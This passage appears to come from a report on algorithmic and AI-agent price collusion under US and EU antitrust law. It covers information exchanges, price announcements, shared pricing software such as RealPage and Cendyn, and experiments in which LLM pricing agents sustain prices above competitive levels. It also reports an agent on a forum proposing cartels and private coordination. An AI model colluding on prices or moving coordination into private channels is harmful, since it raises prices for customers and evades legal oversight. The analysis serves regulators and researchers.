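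These effects are large, but the estimates come from one side's expert in a case that settled before trial. The lawsuits that led to the suspension also gave processors a reason to price more cautiously, and the pandemic disrupted meat markets a few months later. The bacon results are harder to dismiss, because prices moved in the expected direction both when the reports began and when they ended.

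### American law on exchanging data

An exchange of information can itself be the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires, even if nobody agreed on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes asked one another for the latest price charged or quoted to particular customers, and answered because they expected the same help in return. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge those prices. The 18 companies sold about 90% of the boxes from plants in the south-eastern United States, the boxes were much alike, and the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range.

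Nine years later, in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, the Court made clear that such exchanges are not always illegal. Plasterboard makers had telephoned competitors to check the prices they were offering. The Court said that exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive, so judges have to consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. It added that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to cause harm.

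*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to wages. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged detailed salary data to keep pay down. In an opinion by Judge Sonia Sotomayor, a federal appeals court in New York allowed the case to proceed. The companies had allegedly shared current salaries and future salary budgets as well as past pay. A consultant combined the data, but some of the results covered as few as three companies. The employees could not see the data, so they could not use it to ask for higher pay.

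Companies once had a simpler guide in Statement 6 of the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 1996 policy on health care. It set out a safe harbour, conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge an exchange of prices and costs. A third party had to run the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25%, and it had to be impossible to identify an individual provider's prices.

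Lawyers applied these conditions far beyond health care. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the commission did so in July. Doha Mekki, a senior official at the department, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

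The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged in February 2026 that the 2024 withdrawal had left companies without guidance. It and the Justice Department asked the public which topics new guidelines should cover, suggesting algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics. Comments were due by 24 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which asked a panel of antitrust experts what the guidelines should contain. Several wanted the safe harbours back. One thought fixed numbers of competitors or months were unnecessary, but that firms needed standards to judge their risk.

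The proposed Agri Stats settlement, filed in May 2026, shows what information sharing the Justice Department now considers safe enough in one industry. Agri Stats must stop issuing sales reports and sharing non-public prices among processors, and it must not share most plant-level production, cost and labour data. The information it shares must be at least 45 days old on average, and Agri Stats must offer most of its reports to any interested buyer on reasonable terms. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) links these terms to the limits on competitors' data in the department's settlement with RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software.

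The age limit may have less effect than the other terms. Agri Stats' weekly reports would clearly fail it, because their data was 6 to 13 days old. But the data in the monthly reports was already 30 to 60 days old, or about 45 days on average, so the ban on plant-level data is likely to affect those reports more than the age limit.

### European law on exchanging data

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more specific. They list exchanges of information that the Commission will usually treat as restrictions by object, meaning that it does not need to prove an effect on the market. The list includes exchanges of prices and pricing intentions, current and future production capacity, and demand forecasts.

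The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Banco BPN* (2024) that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even if it does not support any wider cartel. For more than ten years, banks in Portugal had exchanged information about loans, including the interest margins they intended to charge and how much each bank had lent in the previous month. The Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million without alleging that they had agreed on rates.

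For the court, it was enough that the banks had exchanged confidential and strategic information in a way that reduced uncertainty about their future conduct. An intended change in margins is clearly strategic. Information about the past can be strategic too, if rivals can combine it with what they already know to work out a bank's plans. This part of the ruling matters for AI agents because they are good at combining scattered information.

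### Four tests and how agents strain them

Both legal systems distinguish information about the future from information about the past. Future prices help sellers choose terms, while past prices mainly help them catch cheats. This distinction is harder to draw with software. If a firm gives a rival its pricing agent's code or prompt, the rival can run a copy and learn how the agent is likely to respond to a price cut, even though the firm has not disclosed any price. It makes sense to treat such material as information about future prices, although no American or European court has ruled on the question.

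Aggregating data hides less when few sellers supply it. If two sellers receive the simple average of their prices, each can calculate the other's price exactly. Agri Stats sometimes reported on product categories with only two participants. Larger groups make it harder to identify a seller, but Awaya and Krishna show that they do not always prevent collusion.

Whether data counts as old depends on how often prices change. The Justice Department notes that information several months old can still describe the current market if customers renew their contracts only once or twice a year. For sellers whose agents change prices every five minutes, yesterday's prices may have little commercial value, but they still show whether a rival kept to the agreement, which may be all a cartel needs.

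Under the Commission's guidelines, information is genuinely public if competitors and customers can all obtain it equally easily and cheaply. A common argument for publication is that customers can use the data to find a better price. But Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to restaurants and supermarkets. One of its employees explained to a restaurant group's representative that it would be awkward if buyers could quote a processor's profits in negotiations.

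Publishing prices can also help sellers collude. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the actual prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They thought the most likely reason was that companies could now see one another's previously secret discounts.

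This strengthens an objection from the campaign group Economic Liberties (2026), which points out that the Agri Stats settlement does not stop processors from posting sensitive data on a website. Meat buyers would then no longer be at a disadvantage in negotiations, but processors could still watch one another. Publication should therefore count in favour of an exchange only where customers use the data.

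### Withholding price history from one agent

Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when one of two patient sellers has less information. Their theory extends the cartel condition to a rival that notices a price cut only with probability ρ. The cartel holds if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With profits of 16, 10 and 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + ρ). It is 0.5 if the rival notices every price cut, about 0.67 if it notices half of them, and about 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

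In the experiment, one DeepSeek agent saw its own history and its rival's past prices, while the other saw only its own history. The average price fell from $1.80 to about $1.58, or from 22% to 7% above the competitive price. With GPT-5-mini, it fell from 57% to 42% above the competitive price. Both drops were 15 percentage points, but this removed about two-thirds of DeepSeek's excess over the competitive price and only about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's average price of $2.09 was still above the monopoly price of $1.92.

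One DeepSeek run that Keppo and colleagues describe suggests how the missing data mattered. The agent without rival data chose $1.60 in the second round and stayed there. The other agent tried $1.65 in round 7, perhaps to see whether its rival would follow. It got no response, later tested $1.55, and settled there. By the demand formula, the most profitable price for the current period against a rival at $1.60 was about $1.53, so the agent with rival data was pricing almost as a competitive seller would.

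The agent without data, by contrast, would have earned more in the current period by charging about $1.51 instead of $1.60. Some of the remaining 7% may therefore reflect one seller's poor guess about the market. Further limits on data would not correct that guess and might make it worse.

The results support the theory behind the RealPage case, in which competitors shared non-public data, but less directly than Keppo and colleagues believe. They withheld past prices that shops normally display, and only from one side. An order against a data exchange would usually restrict every participant but leave displayed prices alone. To test such an order, researchers would need to study a market with secret discounts and compare sellers who all receive sales data with sellers who receive none.

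### Better forecasts can tempt sellers to undercut

In *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019), Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker argue that better data can also weaken a cartel. A demand forecast helps members choose the most profitable price for each day, but it also helps each member see when undercutting the others would be most profitable. In their model, better forecasts can therefore lower prices and make customers better off.

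Suppose two vending machines earn $1 per bottle at the cartel price, and either 10 or 30 customers come each day, with equal probability. If neither seller can predict which, cheating gains an average of $10 today and loses an average of $10 on every later day. The cartel holds at a discount factor of 0.5 or more. If both can predict demand, cheating on a busy day gains $15 and the threshold rises to 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.55, the sellers would have to cut their margin on busy days to about 52 cents to make cheating unprofitable.

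This argument is strongest when a cartel is barely stable. In the same example, at a discount factor of 0.9999, which is typical of sellers that change prices daily, a forecast would make cheating worthwhile only if demand on the busiest day were almost 10,000 times the average. Sellers are closer to the threshold if they have short horizons or if cheating in their market stays hidden for months.

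The argument does show why a regulator should distinguish between data on customers and data on rivals. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bimpikis and colleagues, which found that restricting competing firms' access to consumer data can harm consumers. Some data covers both customers and rivals, such as records of apartment rents, which show what rival landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay.

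### Announcing prices to rivals and customers

In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken processor, told investors on a conference call that the company had no reason to increase production. According to the Agri Stats complaint, he said the data he received "tells me that nobody's going to ramp up." Investors had a legitimate interest in this, but any competitor listening also learned that Sanderson did not plan to expand.

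Companies have used such calls to send more explicit proposals. On a call in 2004, the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, said the company would raise its prices and stop trying to win back market share. The executive also threatened to resume the price war if the other publisher, News America, kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting collusion and settled the case in 2006.

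Chassang and Ortner note that the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* seems to shield some reasonable public communication from antitrust law, because another agency already regulates securities markets. The FTC has relied on consent orders, which are settlements in which a firm agrees to change its conduct without admitting guilt.

In the early 1990s, US airlines negotiated fares through announcements that few customers read. They sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they jointly owned and which distributed the fares to travel agents and other airlines. An airline could file a higher fare with a starting date several weeks away. The increase took effect if the other airlines matched it, and otherwise the airline could postpone or withdraw it before losing any passengers. Airlines also attached codes to fares linking different routes, so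 a rival could see that a discount on one of its important routes was a response to the rival's own discount elsewhere.

The Justice Department sued eight airlines and the publishing company in 1992. Under settlements that a court approved by 1994, the airlines had to stop using most advance starting dates and linking codes. Amalia Miller's *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010) found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines could still see one another's current fares and may have learned to coordinate through them.

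A European case about container ships led to more detailed rules. Shipping lines regularly announced increases in their rates, in dollars per container, usually three to five weeks ahead. The announcements did not give customers the full price and did not bind the shipping lines. The European Commission worried that the companies were using them to test one another's intentions. In 2016, 14 shipping lines made commitments to settle the case:

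- They would stop announcing increases without the full price, and would list its main elements, such as the basic rate and fuel charges.
- They would not announce a price more than 31 days before it took effect, because customers usually begin to book in large numbers at about that time.
- They would treat an announced price as a maximum for as long as it was valid.

The maximum prevents a company from raising its announced price to match a rival's higher one, but a company can still announce an increase, wait to see whether rivals follow, and charge less if they don't. The time limit makes this riskier because customers are already choosing where to book.

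Laboratory evidence suggests that announcements are much less useful to a cartel than private conversation. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016), Joseph Harrington, Roberto Hernan Gonzalez and Praveen Kujal let some groups of sellers make non-binding price announcements and let others chat freely in writing. Sellers who could only make announcements coordinated on a high price only when there were two of them and they were identical. When sellers differed, announcements still raised prices, but the sellers showed little sign of coordinating. Sellers who could chat coordinated on high prices whether or not they were identical. The advantage of chat over announcements was greater when there were more sellers or when they differed.

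The sellers in the experiment could announce only a price. The Valassis speech and the airlines' codes also included conditions and threats, so real announcements can be closer to conversation. An LLM agent that can attach a sentence to its price announcement can also communicate more than those sellers could.

### Agents on forums and in price listings

Agents already discuss coordination in public. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that on 5 February an agent started a thread there called "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels." The agent suggested that agents vote for one another's posts and use the status they gained to launch a digital token, and it invited interested agents to contact it privately. The thread drew hundreds of comments within days. It did not concern the price of anything the agents' principals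 sold, but an agent could use such a forum to find partners for a price cartel and then move to private messages.

Addleshaw Goddard asks whether information is public if every AI agent can reach it but people can't. Under the Commission's definition, a price listing should count as public if shoppers' own agents can read it as easily as sellers' agents can. If an agent needs a seller's account to read it, the listing is closer to a private exchange, however many sellers have access.

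The table applies the four tests to things an agent might post. The last column is a judgement about risk, not settled law.

| What the agent posts | What the tests show | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Today's price, in a listing that shoppers use | Current and individual, but customers need it | Low, though rivals can still watch it |
| A rise in the price of bottled water in three weeks, which the seller can withdraw | Future and individual, and of little use to shoppers | High |
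| Next month's full price for freight, as customers start to book | Future and individual, but customers can plan with it | Moderate |
| Last week's sales, on a forum for sellers' agents | Recent and individual, and hidden from customers | High |
| Last quarter's total sales of 20 firms, open to anyone | Old, aggregated and public | Low |

The container-shipping commitments would work well for listings that software reads. A marketplace could reject any listing without a full price, and could refuse prices that take effect further ahead than customers normally buy. For bottled water, that would mean no advance dates. The marketplace could also remove free-text notes that only sellers' agents read.

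A price can contain a coded message. *Collusive Bidding* (Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, 2000) describes how some bidders in an American auction of radio spectrum in 1996 and 1997 ended their bids with the code number of a different licence. US West, which was competing with McLeod for licence 378 in Rochester, Minnesota, bid $313,378 for a licence in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod could read this as a threat that US West would keep bidding in Iowa until McLeod gave up the Rochester licence. The Federal Communications Commission later made bidders choose from preset amounts. A marketplace could similarly require agents to round prices to the nearest five cents, which would leave little room for codes and cost customers almost nothing.

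## How a shared provider or model can align rivals

Rules about messages and price listings work only if sellers have to signal to one another to align their prices. Rivals that get their prices from the same supplier, or from agents with the same training, may reach similar prices without signaling. The phrase "a shared algorithm" is used for three arrangements, which differ in what information passes between the rivals.

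| Arrangement | What passes between rivals | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies: rivals buy the same pricing software and each runs it on its own data | Nothing beyond the prices they can already see | A pricing rule that the provider designed |
| Pooled data: rivals send private data to one provider, which recommends prices to all of them | Private data, indirectly, through the recommendations | The rule and the data |
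| Shared language model: rivals run separate agents on the same model | Nothing beyond the prices they can already see | Training, and the habits that come from it |

Whether competitors pool private data can affect how a court rules. Two American appeals courts reached different results in cases about hotel pricing software, apparently because only one group of guests had adequately alleged such pooling, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels*.

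### What a software provider gains from high prices

Unlike a hotel that writes its own pricing program, a software provider profits from selling the program rather than rooms. It often sells to several competitors, so the program may compete against itself. British regulators have warned that a widely used program could therefore raise prices. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, asked how a provider would design the program if each buyer decided independently whether to pay for it. He found that the provider would not raise the average price.

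The numbers in Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, help to show why. Each unit costs a seller $10, and a seller's sales are

q = a − p + 0.75P

where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals, and a is the strength of demand, which averages 100. The software can track a, while sellers without it know only the average. If nobody has the software, every seller charges $88. Suppose that half the sellers buy it and that demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150.

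| Average price set by the software | Profit with the software, before the fee | Profit without it | Most a seller would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 | $6,417 | $6,084 | $333 |
| $113 | $6,982 | $7,023 | Nothing |

A cartel of half the sellers would choose $113. Everyone earns more at that price, but a seller without the software earns the most, because it can undercut the others at $94. No seller deciding alone would buy software that left it worse off than rivals without it, so the provider keeps the average price at $88.

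The provider can still raise prices at busy times. In the example, its program charges $104 when demand is 120 and $72 when demand is 80. If sellers designed their own programs, they would charge about $100 and $76. The provider takes into account that each user gains if the other users also charge more when demand is strong. Sellers without the software can't exploit this, because they can't tell when demand is strong. Harrington found that customers lose overall even though the average price is unchanged.

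In these models, sellers that buy the program have to follow it. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let sellers ignore the program's recommendations. When the program recommends $104, a seller would earn more by charging about $101, so the provider threatens to cut off any seller that doesn't comply. The threat works if sellers care enough about future profits. The provider could also use the threat to enforce a higher average price, but it would earn less in fees.

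This reassuring result depends on buyers knowing how the program sets prices before they pay for it. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that providers usually keep this secret. Harrington (2025) argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a provider may sometimes have a reason to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or even their knowledge.

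### A test for an agreement to adopt

If sellers agree to buy the software together, each compares its profit when all of them have it with its profit when none do. Nobody in the group expects to stay out and undercut the rest, so the provider can charge the most by acting as a cartel manager. The software then sets higher prices as more sellers join, because fewer are left outside to undercut them. With the same numbers as before, average prices would be:

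| Share of sellers using the software | Users, if each decided alone | Users, if they agreed to adopt | Other sellers, if the users agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $88 | $97 | $89 |
| 50% | $88 | $113 | $94 |
| 75% | $88 | $142 | $105 |

Harrington bases a test on this difference. An authority compares cities or years with different adoption rates and checks whether users' average price rises with adoption. If it does, he proposes treating that as a plus factor. The sellers need not have talked to one another, because a provider could offer a contract that takes effect only if enough competitors sign it, or a fee that falls as more of them join.

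An authority that has the program can test it for an agreement without market data, by feeding in many levels of demand and comparing versions designed for different adoption rates. Wider adoption raises prices at nearly every level of demand if there is an agreement, but without one it raises them when demand is above average and lowers them when demand is below average.

The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the data cover mostly busy periods, prices will rise with adoption even if sellers decided independently. If sellers with high costs adopt first, their high prices can hide an agreement. Harrington discloses that, after starting the study, he worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing software.

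A more basic problem with Harrington's test is that the programs in his model respond only to demand, not to rivals' prices. Programs that collude tacitly by reacting to one another's prices could also charge more where more sellers use them. Harrington notes that German petrol stations show the pattern his test is designed to detect, but nobody has shown that they agreed to adopt the software. A positive result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of an agreement.

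### Rents set with RealPage's software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to managers of American apartment buildings. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of its recommendations (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). RealPage says its software uses combined, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to rent.

The software would recommend higher rents if it estimated demand for all its clients' buildings together rather than for each building alone. If one building raises its rent, tenants can move to a neighbour, but if every building does, they have fewer places to go. Using an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated that a 1% rent increase would reduce demand by 4.8% for a typical building acting alone and by 1.9% for the whole market.

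Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings with and without pricing software in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Rents could differ because the software responded faster to changes in demand, or because it maximised its users' joint profit. These explanations make different predictions, except in a boom.

| Comparison | Faster response | Joint profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the 2008–2010 recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
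| Users and non-users in the 2014–2016 recovery | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | The same | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users in areas where more buildings had the same software | Rents and occupancy both rise or both fall | Rents rise and occupancy falls | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

The recession results are strong evidence that the software helped managers respond to demand. The comparison between areas suggests that it also coordinated rents, though local cost differences could produce the same pattern.

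To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose among buildings. They then calculated each building's implied costs twice, first assuming that managers maximised their own profit and then assuming that users of the same software maximised their joint profit. If an assumption is correct, the costs it implies should be unrelated to factors that affect only how far a building can raise its rent above cost. The joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of RealPage's YieldStar and, separately, for users of a competing product, LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

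Pooled data alone may not explain the LRO result. In its lawsuit against RealPage, the Justice Department said that LRO did not need the same type and quantity of competitors' private data as YieldStar. If both groups still priced as though they were maximising joint profit, a common pricing rule may be enough to coordinate rents. A law that only stopped providers from pooling private data might then leave much of the problem unsolved.

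Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rents in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month across the roughly 4.2 million homes that used the software comes to about $1.3 billion. They had no access to the software, so they cannot explain how it coordinated rents, and they do not claim that anyone broke the law.

The estimate may be modest because apartment buildings are usually nearly full. A full building can't take in tenants who leave a more expensive neighbour, so the two barely compete and gain little by coordinating. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) develop this argument in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*. They also find that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition, because landlords then compete based on how many homes are actually empty instead of how many usually are.

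Other research is less favourable to data sharing. In Aleksenko and Miklós-Thal's model (*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*), pooling data makes rivals' prices move together more closely, and the effect is stronger if they share a provider than if each designs its own program. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026) are developing a method to separate rent increases that better information could explain from those that would require landlords to punish one another. Their preliminary draft leaves open the possibility that shared information can change rents without collusion.

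### Batteries on the Australian grid

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) directly examines bids from large batteries in Australia, which store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Battery owners set goals and limits, and software calculates and submits the bids. The study found that two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider was known.

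Eschenbaum looked for times when a battery held back power that its owner could have sold at a profit. Selling it would have lowered the market price, including for batteries owned by other companies. Because the market's rules for choosing bids are known, Eschenbaum could change one bid and recalculate what everyone would have earned.

In the evening peak, the software passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of rival owners' batteries using the same provider. It gave those rivals' profits about as much weight as the owner's own. This happened only where the provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bid close to the market price. Above about 70%, one owner usually held most of that capacity, so there were too few rivals to test.

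Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 matched groups of batteries that used different providers, to check whether any similar group would give the same result. None explained the bids as well as the original group did. The estimated cost to consumers was small, about $5.5 million a year, but the number of batteries is growing quickly. A merger authority that looked only at ownership would count these batteries as independent competitors.

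These results fit Harrington's theory better than they may seem to. His model predicts that a provider will raise prices when demand is strong, as it is during evening peaks, even if its customers have no agreement. It also predicts lower prices when demand is weak, which the evening test can't show. Eschenbaum's 30% threshold is still useful to a regulator because it suggests a shared provider does little harm until it serves a substantial part of a market.

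### Four sellers and four language models

Sellers can build their agents on the same language model without sharing a pricing provider. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested what difference the choice of model makes. Four sellers' agents set prices for 200 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The agents could not send messages, but each saw prices from the last 20 periods. Lee used the cheapest current models from four developers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model.

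Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each. The table covers the last 50 periods of each run, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods. A profit gain of 100% means sellers earned the monopoly profit. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
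| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | $2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | $1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | $1.55 | 2 of 20 |
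| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned little because they charged too much, not because they competed. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around $3.00 and drove customers away. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at exactly $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. On average, customers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were worse off than they would have been under a cartel charging $2.05.

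Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek produced higher profits than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT produced lower profits. The clearest reduction came in the market with one seller using each model, though it was not significant on every test Lee used. Requiring rivals to use different models could raise prices in some markets, particularly those with only two models.

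Gemini tended to lead on price. It always opened at $3.00, higher than the other models did on average, and stopped cutting its price while it was still high. The sellers that followed it earned more. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and had a gain of 87%. Across the paired markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

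A regulator that traced a price increase to the firm whose agent started it would therefore often find the firm that gained least, while the firm that gained most might have an agent that only followed.

Lee calls the high profits collusion, but there is little sign that the agents punished undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. If all four sellers were charging the monopoly price, one could raise its profit by about 70% by cutting its price to $1.50. The agents may simply have stopped looking for better prices once the market was calm. Lee tested only the cheapest models with one prompt, and more capable agents might notice such opportunities or learn to deter undercutting.

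### Is a shared model a channel?

A shared language model can align rivals' prices even though it is not, strictly speaking, a channel between them. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at $3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers opened at $2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. If one firm had privately told its agent about a new cost or a planned sale, the shared model would not have passed that on to the others.

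Shared training can still partly replace a communication channel. Sellers that open at the same price have a common starting point without having to propose one, although $3.00 was a poor choice in this market. An agent that knew its rival ran on the same model could also try to predict the rival's price by considering what it would do in the rival's place. Lee did not tell the agents which models their rivals used, so the experiment doesn't show how much this would help.

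Models seem to share habits outside markets too. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites research in which, when models could not communicate, those from the same family more often converged on the same choice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the similarity that agents have anyway from the similarity they adopt because they benefit from it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that in those games, language models stayed similar even when the players earned more by choosing differently, while people diverged. Sellers compete on price by charging less than their rivals, so agents that find it hard to act differently from one another may undercut less.

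But the evidence that sharing a model makes collusion more likely is weak. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents decided how much of two products to sell. Pairs using the same model colluded no more strongly than pairs using models from different developers. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing models of different sizes barely reduced prices, though pairing a language model with a Q-learner did reduce them. How a particular model sets prices seems to matter more than whether rivals share it.

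Similar predictions can also raise prices without collusion. Suppose two sellers each use a model to guess what a customer will pay, and each quotes $3 to half its customers and $2 to the rest. Every customer is willing to pay $3 but takes the lower quote. If the models' guesses are unrelated, both sellers quote $3 to only a quarter of customers, and the average price paid is $2.25. If the guesses are identical, both quote $3 to half of them, and the average is $2.50. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that firms can gain from correlated predictions, and that the correlation can come from using the same algorithm or sharing training data. Banning messages between the sellers would not change the result, and neither seller would be punishing the other.

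A shared model could carry one seller's plans to another if its developer trained new versions on clients' private conversations or let competing firms' agents use the same stored notes. The arrangement would then resemble pooled data, and a regulator could treat it that way. If the agents share only their training, there is no communication between them to block, and the developer is better placed than any one seller to change how they all price.

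## How courts and legislatures restrict common pricing intermediaries

Ten competing hotels can each sign a contract with the same pricing software provider without communicating with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a court has to decide whether the hotels made ten separate purchases or reached an understanding with each other through the provider.

American lawyers picture the second possibility as a wheel in which the provider is the hub, each hotel is a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. If there is a rim, the hotels have fixed prices with their competitors, which is illegal per se. Otherwise, courts judge the provider's contracts with each hotel under the rule of reason. In *Interstate Circuit*, evidence of the rim came from a letter that named every distributor. Users of pricing software receive no such letter, so plaintiffs have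 to infer an agreement from how the software works and what its users know.

### Two lawsuits over the same hotel software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over software from Cendyn. The Las Vegas guests first argued that the hotels had conspired with one another in a hub-and-spoke arrangement and that their licences with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade. A Nevada court dismissed both claims, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). On appeal, the guests dropped the conspiracy claim and argued only that the licences, taken together, were unlawful.

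The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the court saw the licences as ordinary sales contracts that left each hotel free to set its own prices. The court added that its analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Law360, *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), which does not mean it endorsed the ruling.

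The Atlantic City guests kept the hub-and-spoke theory. A New Jersey judge dismissed their case too, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*

The guests alleged that each casino-hotel connected Cendyn's software, Rainmaker, to its own records, which continuously supplied current, private data on room prices and occupancy. They said Rainmaker combined this with the same kind of data from competing hotels, calculated a rate for each hotel several times a day, and entered it directly into the hotel's system. According to the guests, only selected staff could change a rate, and they were supposed to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances". The guests also alleged that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode a recommendation, and that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

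According to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%, so revenue per occupied room rose by roughly a third. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, although American consumer prices also rose by about 14% over those years. One defendant, Hard Rock, didn't fit this pattern. After it opened in 2018, its rates showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

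### How the Third Circuit found a rim

The court first considered parallel conduct. All the hotels were using Rainmaker by mid-2018, and their rates then rose as occupancy fell. The hotels objected that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, so a joint decision was unlikely. The court replied that the guests were challenging how the hotels used the software from 2018, not when they bought it. It added that software that learns from data may become able to coordinate prices only after more competitors supply data. An AI agent can also change when its provider updates it, so the date a firm signed up may be a poor guide to when coordination began.

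The court then looked for plus factors. An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because the casino-hotel also loses the guest's gambling revenue. A casino-hotel with falling occupancy should therefore have been tempted to cut its rates, and the court reasoned that keeping them high made sense only if the hotel knew that the others wouldn't undercut it. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation", but earlier in the opinion they had described one, tacit collusion, which is lawful. In a market with few sellers, a hotel may avoid cutting its rates because it expects the others to match the cut.

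The allegations about private data distinguish this case from tacit collusion. The guests alleged that each hotel knew the recommendations it received drew on its rivals' private data, and knew that its rivals knew this too. The Third Circuit inferred that the hotels had committed to a common plan of following the recommendations. The hotels pointed out that they kept the final say over prices, but the court answered that sellers who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they don't always charge those prices.

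The 90% figure is weaker evidence by itself, because a hotel might accept just as many recommendations from a good program that used none of its rivals' data. The figure matters more when hotels also face obstacles to overriding the recommendations, which are hard to explain if the software only gives advice. If an AI agent sets prices itself, a court would have to look for similar obstacles elsewhere, for example by checking whether the principal can freely change the agent's instructions or price limits.

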